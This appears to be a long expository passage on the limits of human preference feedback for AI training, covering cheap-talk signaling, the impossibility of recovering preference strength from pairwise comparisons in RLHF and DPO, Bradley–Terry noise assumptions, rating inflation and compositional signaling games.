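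Hasani Balyani and colleagues then put eight language models in the sender's role. They gave each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and had it send a short message. The models typically reported the state plus their bias, so a model with a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12 reported 0.62. At that bias, messages from seven of the models conveyed an average of 82 percent of the information about the state, compared with 18 percent in equilibrium. The average excludes the eighth model because it broke the message format too often. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

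This exaggeration harms neither the receiver nor the sender if the receiver learns to subtract it. With a bias of 0.1, a user's loss is 0.01 if the company always corrects her exaggeration, compared with 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium. A user whose assistant fits its decoder to her alone can therefore sensibly give truthful or predictably exaggerated feedback, because the assistant will undo any steady exaggeration.

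A weak dislike of lying can also help. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a second channel on which misreporting carries a penalty. As the penalty becomes very small, the most informative equilibrium survives, while full pooling survives only if it is the only equilibrium. A slight reluctance to lie can therefore explain why people use the two-interval code instead of conveying nothing, but it doesn't give them a third interval.

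Honesty is harder to sustain when many people share one decoder. Suppose half of the chatbot's users set the slider honestly and the other half add 0.1 to their true need. A setting of 0.6 then means a need of 0.6 or 0.5, and the company's best response is 0.55. Except near the ends of the scale, the company misses the true need by 0.05, for an average loss of 0.0025. This is less than a tenth of its loss in equilibrium, so the company benefits a lot even from partial honesty.

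This leaves honest users with 0.15 less effort than they want, however, while users who exaggerate get only 0.05 less. Anyone who notices the difference has a reason to start exaggerating, and the music experiment suggests that many people respond quickly once they know how a system interprets them.

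## What comparisons leave out, however many are collected

Suppose a rater is honest, never presses the wrong button, and shares a perfect code with the developer, who can ask her as many questions as he likes. He may still fail to learn what she wants, because none of his questions lets her express it.

### Two people who give the same answers

Two preferences are indistinguishable if the people who hold them would give the same answers to every question the developer asks. A preference is identifiable if no other preference is indistinguishable from it. Whether a preference is identifiable depends on which questions the developer asks, so collecting more answers to the same questions can't make it identifiable.

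Suppose Ana and Ben each compare two answers to a medical question, one of which corrects a factual error, and two versions of a cover letter, one with better style. Both prefer the corrected answer and the letter with better style, but one of them cares more about accuracy and the other cares more about style.

| Improvement | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected fact | 10 | 1 |
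| Better style | 1 | 10 |

Suppose the developer can train a model that makes either improvement, but not both. Ana wants the model that corrects the fact, and Ben wants the one that writes better letters. Their comparisons match, so any rule that picks a model based only on the comparisons picks the same one for both, and one of them gets an improvement worth 1 instead of 10. Every signal here is perfectly clear, but the questions chosen don't distinguish Ana from Ben. This differs from the pooling code, where two preferences shared a signal even though the code could have given them separate ones.

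### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) turn this kind of example into a theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. If each comparison records only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, no algorithm using the comparisons can always select the most preferred of the models it could produce, however large the dataset. The theorem covers both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, and two sets of preferences that rank the answers to each prompt the same way but give the prompts different weights.

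The theorem assumes that a preference ranks whole models and meets four standard conditions: it ranks any two models, it is transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two models with the same third one never reverses their order. Together, these conditions imply that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average value of its answers. The only preference to satisfy is the developer's, so the theorem does not involve disagreement between people.

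"Always" is a demanding standard, since an algorithm fails it by choosing wrongly for just one preference and one set of possible models. The comparisons would be enough if the developer could make both improvements, so Whitfill and Slocum checked whether real training involves such trade-offs by following 100 test examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore gains on some prompts while losing on others, although a higher loss on a comparison need not mean a worse answer.

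Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that learning from even error-free comparisons can produce a model much worse than the best achievable one. They treat training as a choice of which existing strategies a model uses for which requests, and assume that the model can't tell requests apart well enough to pick the best strategy for each. For any such model and any algorithm that learns from these comparisons, there is some objective on which the best achievable model outperforms the one the algorithm produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

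Comparisons may undervalue backtracking, a strategy in which a model rechecks its own reasoning. Suppose backtracking makes the answers to nine out of ten requests worse by 0.1, because they are longer, but prevents an error on the tenth that would make the answer worse by 5. Backtracking then gains 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 over the ten requests but loses nine of the ten comparisons. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater on 50 questions, each with two correct answers, and it mostly preferred the answer without backtracking. Since both answers were correct, however, backtracking had no accuracy advantage in this test.

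### Asking what an improvement is worth

Comparisons are ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is better. Cardinal feedback also records how much better it is. To collect it, Whitfill and Slocum asked people for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from two public collections, and said that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, one response fully answered a question about data structures and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" A pair with a value of 0.13 had two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family."

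Whitfill and Slocum then compared DPO with a version that learns from the amounts. Their first test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. DPO chose the model the labeler preferred in 83 percent of 401 cases, and the version with amounts in 90 percent. Comparisons were therefore enough most of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with amounts was right in 44 and DPO in 16, with ties counting as right for both. The test may favor amounts somewhat, because a labeler who has just priced three improvements may add up the prices when she judges the models.

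In a second test, a reward model replaced the human rater and supplied the exact strength of every preference. The version that used these strengths earned 50 percent more reward on average, which suggests what cardinal feedback could achieve if people gave it without error. The third test used the real judgments to train a chatbot.

| Measure | DPO | Version with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked as the labeler ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
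| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match the theory's prediction, since including the amounts shifted effort from style to substance. But the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. On the unweighted measure, both methods barely beat a coin toss, and the results depend on how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the version with amounts led by 65 percent to 50, and with a stronger one, both fell to 34 percent.

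### When mistakes reveal strength

The main reply to the theorem is that real people waver. The usual formula in RLHF, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that they choose the better answer with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference in value. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent. If Ana answers each question many times, she will pick the corrected fact almost every time and the better style only 73 percent of the time, while Ben will do the reverse. The developer can then work back from a frequency *p* to the strength of the preference:

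gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Noise in the comparisons helps here because its rate depends on how much the person cares about the choice. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind narrow down a reward function further than error-free ones. They also warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

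### How much depends on the form of the noise

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors follow a logistic curve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes this assumption and the natural alternative, a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Under a standard normal curve, Ana's frequencies of 73.1 and 99.995 percent correspond to gaps of 0.62 and 3.91, a ratio of about 6 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Suppose the developer can either correct one fact for her or improve the style of eight letters. Correcting the fact is worth more under the logistic curve, by 10 to 8, but improving the letters is worth more under the normal curve, by 4.9 to 3.9.

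*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choices alone can't settle which assumption about noise is right, because nobody observes the values behind the choices. Without any such assumption, even a majority of choices proves little about which answer a person values more. Suppose her momentary feeling favors one answer by 1 on 60 percent of occasions and the other by 4 on the remaining 40 percent. She usually picks the first, but on average she values the second more, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

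A model that predicts choices well may also fail to measure what matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose predicted choice frequencies come closest to the real ones. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that fixes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the model scores the two improvements as equally large, and a different noise curve wouldn't change that. Choice frequencies reflect how easily people can tell which answer is better, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

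Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts were more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution would be. This is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the model applies that distribution to errors about a single pair and does not specify how gaps vary from pair to pair.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi consider a noise model in which an answer worth *u*₁ beats one worth *u*₂ with probability *u*₁/(*u*₁ + *u*₂). An answer worth 1 then beats one worth 0.5 two thirds of the time, and an answer worth 0.02 beats one worth 0.01 just as often. Because the probability depends only on the ratio of the two values, comparisons don't show how much the request itself matters. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that training can again end far from the best model.

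Large gaps are hard to measure even if the logistic curve is right. A gap of 10 produces about one contrary choice in 22,000, and a gap of 5 produces about one in 150, so a hundred identical answers could easily have come from either. Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so the reward model has to estimate frequencies from similar pairs.

Response times offer another clue to the strength of a preference, since people usually decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's comparisons by speed and trains a model on the ranking. In simulations, this method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But people also spot a spelling mistake quickly, so speed, like frequency, may reflect how easy a difference is to notice rather than how much it matters.

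### One answer from each of many people

Pooling people's comparisons can also hide which answer is better on average. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant makes 80 percent of users worse off by 1 unit and the rest better off by 10, so mentioning it is better on average. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, the answer without the grant wins 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.00005 = 58.5 percent of comparisons. It wins the same percentage in a population where everyone slightly prefers it, by 0.34 units. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell these populations apart, even though mentioning the grant is better on average only in the first. Gölz and colleagues prove more generally that one comparison per person can't guarantee the best average outcome, even with unlimited people.

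*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes the fitting method so that, under some assumptions, it ranks answers correctly by average value. Those assumptions must exclude at least one of the two populations above, since no method can be right about both. In simulations, the change cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent.

Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two populations. People would give the same answer both times in 69 percent of cases in the first population and 51 percent in the second. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are needed to rank models. With the best methods, the number per person and task grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two models. Halving Δ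 therefore adds a fixed number of repeats with these methods, but it can quadruple the number needed when simply averaging the standard estimates.

Few datasets include the same person answering the same comparison more than once. Aiyer and Shao note that the comparison site Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. Their result also requires a person's repeated answers to be independent, so someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it will seem to have a very strong preference.

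### Which differences matter

A developer doesn't need to identify a preference completely. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Multiplying all of Ana's values by the same positive number, so that 10 and 1 become 20 and 2, wouldn't change which model she wants. Neither would adding the same amount to the value of every answer to one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that only these two changes, alone or together, leave all preferences between models intact.

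Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change to the reward, called potential shaping. Each tile in the dog's yard is given a number, and the change in that number is added to the reward for each step. If later rewards aren't discounted, these additions sum to zero around any loop, so the dog gains nothing from them by walking in circles. The teachers' praise in the earlier experiments did not sum to zero around loops.

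If a system only has to pick the best answer to each prompt, the order of preference is enough, as Sun and colleagues argue. Strength of preference matters when improvements compete, as they do for Ana and Ben, or when outcomes are uncertain. A person may rank a great result above a mediocre one and a mediocre one above a disaster, but an assistant can't determine from that ranking whether to accept a 10 percent risk of disaster for a chance at the great result.

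Comparisons can reveal how strong a preference is if they are between the right things. The question "Which of these two improvements would you rather have?" distinguishes Ana from Ben. To measure the ratio, the developer can offer Ana a choice between the better style for certain and the corrected fact with probability *p*. She switches at *p* = 0.1, and seven well-chosen questions can locate this threshold to within one percentage point, although each answer still carries at most one bit. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free choices between such gambles determine a reward function up to harmless changes. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but not to every kind of comparison.

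Whether a difference in preferences is harmless can depend on the system's situation. The difference between Ana and Ben stops mattering if a later model can make both improvements. A harmless difference can also start to matter. Skalse and colleagues show that reward functions that agree in the training environment can disagree almost arbitrarily in another.

### The trouble with amounts

People find it hard to report consistently how strongly they prefer something. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people choose the better answer in most pairs and rate it as slightly better, better or much better. Their agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner, but this also removed the hardest cases.

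The same study found modest gains from using preference strength. A reward model that ignored it scored 91.5 on the RewardBench test, while one that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7. One trained on separate ratings of each answer scored 93.0. However, RewardBench checks only whether the better answer gets the higher score, so it doesn't test whether a model correctly compares the sizes of different improvements.

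A developer may not need to ask how strongly raters prefer one answer to another for every pair. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting method that combines rankings with a few such cardinal questions and always stays within a constant factor of the best result. The number of these questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Raters could, for instance, provide some of this information by flagging especially bad answers.

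To measure preferences in money, Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a labeler however much she has, and nobody actually paid. Labelers agreed only about 67 percent of the time on a small shared set of examples. Asking for amounts also gives raters of a shared model room to exaggerate, which can benefit them.

Comparing amounts between people is harder still. A wealthy user might offer $20 for a nicer layout while a student offers $5 for information about a grant she badly needs. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also hides the difference between someone who cares deeply about every answer and someone who hardly cares. Asking a labeler more questions about her own choices can't correct this, because she would make the same choices, even between gambles, if all her values were ten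 times as large.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require people to state how strongly they prefer an answer, but it also puts them on a common scale, by assuming that everyone is equally prone to error. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that feedback varies with the person, the context and the time. If a careful rater picks the better answer 88 percent of the time and a hurried one 73 percent, the careful rater's estimated preference under the model is twice as strong, even if the two care equally.

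## Whether adding more signals helps

A developer who suspects that a rating form merges different preferences can add more buttons, which raises the limit on what one press can convey, since *k* signals can carry up to log₂ *k* bits. But a person and her assistant may not make good use of the signals they have. In the partial pooling code, they have three ratings for three preferences, but these ratings convey no more than two could.

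### Spare signals in simulated games

Barrett varied the number of signals in games with three and four equally likely states. For each combination he simulated 200 pairs of urn learners, with a million rounds per pair.

| States | Signals | Best possible success rate | Pairs that fell short of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
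| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 18.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1.5% |

One spare signal prevented most of the failures. The benefit of a second is less certain, because the failure rates of 3 percent and 1.5 percent represent only six and three pairs. Even a game with no failures in 200 runs could have a true failure rate of about 1 percent.

With four states, adding a fourth signal raised average success from about 75 to 95 percent, even though pairs got stuck most often when there were exactly as many signals as states. A four-state pair that gets stuck usually still succeeds three quarters of the time, which is the best that three signals allow.

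The four lucky rounds described earlier show how a spare signal helps. The pair's first successes were B with rating 2, A with 1, A with 3 and C with 2. With three ratings, the next success for C has a 62 percent chance of using rating 2 again, which would strengthen the merging of B and C. Suppose the form had a fourth rating from the start and the same four successes occurred. Rating 4 has no history, so the assistant still responds to it with C a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for ratings 1 and 3. The chance that C's next success uses rating 2 falls from 62 to 49 percent.

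Adding signals also raises the share of possible codes that are good. With three preferences and three ratings, urn learning can end in 15 patterns, 6 of which distinguish every preference. Applying the same condition from Hu and colleagues to more ratings gives 36 of 48 patterns with four ratings and 150 of 165 with five. These shares don't predict how often pairs succeed, because some patterns are much more likely than others. With three ratings, most of the possible patterns pool preferences under one rating, but only about a tenth of pairs end up with such a pattern.

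The drawback of adding signals is that synonyms can develop, as they did in every successful pair with spare signals in Barrett's runs. Synonyms do no harm once the assistant knows them all, but it has to learn each one separately. If a person divides her presses for A evenly among three ratings, each rating gets only a third of the successes.

### How one preference can use up the spares

With three preferences and four ratings, three of the ratings can end up signaling A while the fourth signals both B and C. Hu and colleagues' theorem covers any number of states and signals, so urn learning reaches this code with positive probability. With a hundred ratings, 99 could in principle signal A, and the sender and receiver would still succeed only two thirds of the time.

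A button that the developer adds later has an advantage, because nobody has given it a meaning yet. For example, the stuck pair from Barrett's sample run could get a fourth signal, with one ball for it in each of the sender's urns and a new urn for the receiver. The sender has already had about 333,000 successes in state A, 206,000 in B and 127,000 in C. It is more likely to try the new signal in states with fewer successes, so there is an 81 percent chance that the signal's first success is for B or C. Either would give one of the merged states its own signal. But the pair would need about 1.3 million more rounds on average to get that first success, partly because the urns keep filling with other balls. A person who notices a new button and tries it would be much faster.

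Once a merged preference has its own signal, that signal tends to win. Lipowska and Lipowski (2022), in *Stability and Evolution of Synonyms and Homonyms in Signaling Game*, analyze the competition between a word with one meaning and a word with two. Suppose a person who wants C can press rating 2, which she shares with B and which succeeds half the time, or rating 4, which always succeeds. Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of balls for ratings 2 and 4 in her C urn. She presses each in proportion to its balls, so on average

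d*x*/d*y* = ½ × *x*/*y*,

which means that *x* grows only in proportion to √*y*. If rating 2 starts with 100 balls and rating 4 with one, they draw level at about 10,000 each, and then rating 4 pulls ahead. The change may be faster than this. As people who want C leave rating 2, the assistant increasingly associates it with B, so it succeeds for C less than half the time.

The same reasoning explains why synonyms last. If two ratings both always succeed, the factor of ½ disappears and their ratio tends to stay where it is. Lipowska and Lipowski simulated a population with 20 objects and 60 words, and synonyms showed no sign of dying out under ordinary urn learning. They did die out when speakers chose each word with probability proportional to its weight raised to a power greater than 1, which favors the most successful words more strongly. This could free signals for other meanings. However,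 the stronger preference can also protect a shared word. In a test with two objects and two words, the shared word lasted longest at powers of 1.2 and 1.5.

### Inventing a signal when one is missing

Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012), in *Inventing new signals*, let the number of signals grow as the players learn. Ventura, in *Signaling in an Unknown World*, describes the procedure as an urn scheme. For the writing assistant, it works like this:

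1. The person has one urn for each preference. At first, each urn contains a single black ball, and there are no ratings.
2. When she wants C, she draws a ball from her C urn. If it is black, she makes up a new rating. Otherwise she uses the rating marked on the ball.
3. The assistant has no experience with a new rating, so it picks a behavior at random.
4. If the behavior fits, the new rating joins those she can use. She adds a ball for it to her C urn, and the assistant reinforces C as its response. If the behavior doesn't fit, they drop the new rating.
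5. Existing ratings gain balls after each success, as in ordinary urn learning. The black ball always goes back into the urn but never multiplies.

Alexander and colleagues found that invention helps players avoid both full and partial pooling. A rough calculation shows why. In the ordinary trap, C can get its own rating only if the person draws one of the few stray balls in her C urn and, in the same round, the assistant draws a stray C from an urn of mostly A's. If each urn holds about *n* balls, the chance of both is roughly 1/*n*². As *n* grows, these chances add up to a finite total over all rounds, so the pair may play forever without the two draws happening together.

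With invention, the assistant has no learned response to a new rating, so the chance of success is about 1/(3*n*). The sum of these chances grows without limit, so C eventually gets a rating of its own. In Barrett's stuck run, C would succeed through a newly invented signal in about one in 380,000 of the rounds in which it came up, compared with one in 4.5 billion through a stray signal.

This does not prove that inventors always reach a signaling system, because a new signal starts with very few balls and the calculation that it outgrows a shared signal is only approximate. Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove it either, because it assumes a fixed number of signals.

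The sender also keeps inventing signals after the code works. If established ratings nearly always succeed and there are three behaviors to guess from, each preference gains about one more synonym every time its number of successes grows twentyfold. Alexander and colleagues tested two rules for forgetting signals. Under both, the sender occasionally picks one of her urns at random and discards a ball. Every ball in the urn is equally likely to be discarded under the first rule, while every signal in the urn is equally likely to lose a ball under the second. If an urn has 990 balls for one signal and 10 for another, the rarer signal has a 1 percent chance of losing a ball under the first rule and a 50 percent chance under the second. The first rule left the players with many signals they hardly used, and the second made their signaling more efficient.

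Ventura extends the model to a world in which the players also keep discovering new states, at a decreasing rate, much as a person finds out what she wants from an assistant as she uses it. Simulated players quickly learned to communicate if they balanced invention with forgetting. A harsher forgetting rule, which removed a whole signal at once, could make communication impossible. Signals for common states also changed less than signals for rare ones, so a preference that comes up once a year would be among the first to lose its signal.

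### How many levels people can tell apart

Most rating forms don't let people invent a rating, so a designer has to choose the number of levels in advance. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller estimated how finely people can judge a single quality by reviewing experiments in which they identified tones, tastes and other stimuli one at a time. On average they conveyed about 2.6 bits, equivalent to telling 6.5 levels apart without error. Results for different qualities ranged from about 3 to 15 levels.

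If people judge answers about as finely as they judge pitch, replacing two buttons with five stars raises the limit from 1 to 2.32 bits, and replacing the stars with a hundred-point slider adds only about 0.3 bits more. The comparison is rough because helpfulness may be harder to judge than pitch. Miller's estimate also doesn't apply when people compare two things side by side, because they can then detect much smaller differences.

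A rating scale with too many points can even mislead a decoder. If a rater can't reliably distinguish a 71 from a 73, a decoder that treats the 73 as better will learn from noise.

### Why ratings drift toward the top

People may also stop using levels they can tell apart. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) show that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Their data on one online labor market covered more than five million transactions over more than ten years.

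Better service could explain some of the rise in ratings. Filippas and Horton, in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, estimate that in one marketplace at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise came from raters lowering their standards. In their model, a rating is bad if future customers treat it as bad, and giving a bad rating leaves the rater worse off. In a 2019 version of the research, Filippas and colleagues attribute the pressure to avoid bad ratings to raters not wanting to harm the seller.

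Suppose four stars is the norm. A customer who found a job slightly disappointing gives it four instead of three to avoid hurting the seller. If many customers do this, the average rises and a four begins to look like a complaint, so disappointed customers start giving fives.

Because the scale stops at five stars, inflation pushes ratings that used to differ up to the same maximum. If the scale had no maximum, readers could subtract the inflation. In the table, raters start by using all five levels equally often and without error, then all add the same number of stars, up to the maximum.

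| Stars added | Share of ratings that are fives | Bits per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.32 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.92 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.37 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

Although it has three more options, the five-star scale conveys less than a thumbs-up/thumbs-down button that people use equally often in both directions. A sixth star would help only until the same pressure pushed ratings up to it.

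Filippas and Horton could test their explanation because the marketplace introduced a new feedback system. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but ratings began to inflate when it suddenly became public. This suggests that keeping ratings private limits inflation more than adding levels does. Inflation also seems less likely when a person rates her own assistant, since a low rating harms nobody she knows.

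Inflated ratings can still be useful in large numbers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of rating behavior to eBay data in *Learning from Online Ratings*. After 25 transactions, the model's ratings identified a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. As a simpler example, suppose good sellers get the top rating 98 percent of the time and bad sellers 85 percent, and the two types are equally common. A single rating identifies the type correctly only 56.5 percent of the time. After 25 independent ratings, treating anyone with two or more lower ratings as bad is right about 91 percent of the time. But a seller collects ratings from many customers, while a person who wants an unusual kind of answer may rate such answers only a few times a year.

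### Changing the labels instead of adding levels

Developers can also change what the existing levels mean. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, analyzed a randomized trial on an online labor market. The platform added a question to its feedback form and varied the question's wording and answer choices between groups of clients. Some groups saw verbal scales skewed toward the positive end, with several labels for different degrees of good work.

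*Designing Informative Rating Systems*, the published version, reports that these scales produced ratings that were much less inflated and much more informative about seller quality. The second result matters more, because raters could also make ratings less inflated by choosing answers at random.

Specific labels make it harder to give everyone the top rating out of politeness. A client who gives every freelancer five stars can't truthfully call each of them the best she has ever hired. Suppose that 80 percent of ratings on the old scale are fives and each of the other four levels gets 5 percent. Each rating then conveys at most 1.12 bits. If new labels divide the former fives into groups of 40, 25 and 15 percent, and a single label covers everything else, the limit rises to 1.90 bits, even though the new scale has four levels instead of five.

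Garg and Johari also consider how much each level should count when the platform combines ratings into a score, and they develop a method for choosing between designs. The weights matter because the gap between "good" and "great" may differ from the gap between "poor" and "good." A developer who changes the labels but keeps the old numbers has changed how raters express their preferences but not how the platform interprets them.

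The new labels may lose their meaning even after a successful trial. If platforms publish the answers and sellers lose work over anything below the top label, raters will again have a reason to exaggerate. Factual labels may slow this loss of meaning, since exaggerating would require a more obvious lie.

### Problems that extra signals leave in place

When the person and the receiver want different things, the size of the conflict limits how many responses an equilibrium can support. Once a slider has enough positions to reach this limit, adding more conveys nothing further. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe an exception outside equilibrium in *Some dynamics of signaling games*. Players exchange free signals before a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate but both do better if both cooperate. In a small population that rarely tries new strategies,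 players with many signals may cooperate most of the time, even though refusing is the only equilibrium. Because this result is for a small population, it gives little reason to expect the same on a platform with millions of users.

Extra levels also can't add information that a rater doesn't have, as with the two long legal answers described earlier. More signals help her only if one of them conveys something she does know, such as "I can't tell." Without that option she has to guess, and the decoder can't distinguish her guess from a considered choice.

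Adding levels also doesn't help if the decoder groups them together. Suppose a company replaces its thumbs with five stars, but its training software counts four and five stars as approval and everything else as disapproval. Each rating still conveys at most one bit to the system. If users have come to give four stars as a polite complaint, the software counts those complaints as approval. Adding half-stars would fix neither problem, because the software would still sort all ratings into the same two groups.

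Averaging ratings can hide differences in taste even when every rater uses a fine scale perfectly. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran a preregistered online market experiment. When consumers shared tastes, ratings helped them find better products and raised their earnings. When tastes differed, average ratings left average earnings unchanged and shifted earnings toward the type of consumer that the early ratings happened to favor. Showing each type its own ratings restored the gains, as did algorithmic recommendations, but waiting longer before showing the ratings did not.

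If half the audience rates a horror film five stars and the other half rates it one, its average is three, the same as a dull film that everyone rates three. More levels would let viewers give the horror film 4.9 or 1.1 instead, but the average would still be three. Separate averages for people who like horror and people who don't would distinguish the two films, even with only the original five star levels.

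## Whether feedback in words removes the limits

A person who signals with buttons needs a new button for each new combination of wishes, and she and the assistant must then learn what that button means. If she uses language instead, she can express a new combination with words the assistant already knows.

### What combining words saves

Suppose each request to a writing assistant consists of three words, one each for length, format and tone, and each is chosen from ten options. There are then 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible requests, so one request can carry up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, compared with 2.32 for a five-star rating. Pressing one of a thousand buttons could convey as much, but the user and the assistant would have to learn a thousand meanings instead of 30. If the assistant knows which position governs which feature of its answer, it can learn all 30 from ten successful requests,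 because each request uses three of the words.

The assistant saves this effort only if it learns what each word means on its own. If it treats "short, bulleted, formal" as a single name for one kind of answer, learning that name doesn't help it with "short, bulleted, casual," and the pair again has to establish a thousand meanings separately.

Ordinary urn learners do this, as the philosopher David Freeborn explains in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*. In his example, two senders describe a professor's outfit. One signals "dress" or "suit" and the other "red" or "blue." The four outfits are equally likely, and the receiver has to pick the right one. It has one urn for each pair of signals. After enough rounds, each pair carries 2 bits and the receiver nearly always succeeds, so it seems to understand both words.

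The philosopher Michael Franke saw no reason to assume that the parts of such signals mean anything to the players. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher who shared this doubt, turned it into a test. The second sender forgets the word "red" and instead uses "rouge", which the receiver has never encountered. A receiver that understood the parts would still know that "dress, rouge" means some kind of dress, so it would lose only 1 of the 2 bits. Half the outfits are red, so the average loss would be half a bit. But the urn learner has no experience with the pair "dress, rouge" and loses both bits, for an average loss of one bit, which simulations confirm.

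Freeborn accepts the objection but thinks a different receiver can meet it. His minimalist receiver has one urn for each word. When "red" and "dress" lead to a success, it adds a ball for the red dress to both urns. In the long run, half the balls in the "red" urn stand for the red dress and half for the red suit, while the "dress" urn is split between the red dress and the blue dress. If the receiver combines the balls from both urns and draws one, it is right only half the time, so it has to favor the most common ball more strongly. With 100 balls for the red dress and 50 each for the red suit and the blue dress, a receiver that weights each outfit by *e* raised to a tenth of its count picks the red dress 98.7 percent of the time. A simulated receiver of this kind learned the code and lost only about half a bit when "rouge" appeared.

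His generalist receiver keeps track of single words and of every combination. When it meets the new word "rouge," it loses a full bit again if it starts every combination containing that word from scratch. If it assumes that "rouge" has no bearing on what it already knows about "dress," it loses half a bit, but it then takes longer to learn the new word because the old balls outweigh the new ones. It also needs a lot of memory. For the three-word requests, it would have to track 30 words, 300 pairs and 1,000 complete requests.

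A receiver that passes the "rouge" test still may not get the full saving. The minimalist receiver's urns contain balls for whole outfits, so if it has never succeeded with a red dress, its "red" urn contains almost nothing but red suits and its "dress" urn almost nothing but blue dresses. Given "red, dress," it will almost always pick one of those. To understand a combination it has never met, a receiver needs acts that have parts, as the signals do, so that one word can set the color and the other the garment. Freeborn cites experiments in which people worked out new messages from parts they knew, and he presents the puzzle as one about model learners. Language models can also combine familiar parts in new ways, for example by writing a bulleted apology in the style of a weather forecast.

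### Describing what matters instead of what to do

In Lewis's game, one act is right and all the others are equally wrong. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game called signaling bandits, in which each act's value is the sum of the values of its features. The speaker knows what each feature is worth and can tell the listener about one of them. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presented a later version in which the speaker can also name an act. It calls a message about a feature a description and a message that names an act an instruction.

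Their example is mushroom picking. A green mushroom is worth 2, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and a solid color changes nothing. A forager is at a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). A guide can send her one message, after which she may visit other patches alone, each with three of the nine kinds chosen at random. She takes the message literally and picks at random when it doesn't determine her choice.

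| Message | Value in this patch | Average value in a later patch |
|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red one | 1 | 0.25 |
| Blue is worth −2 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Green is worth 2 | 0 | 1.29 |

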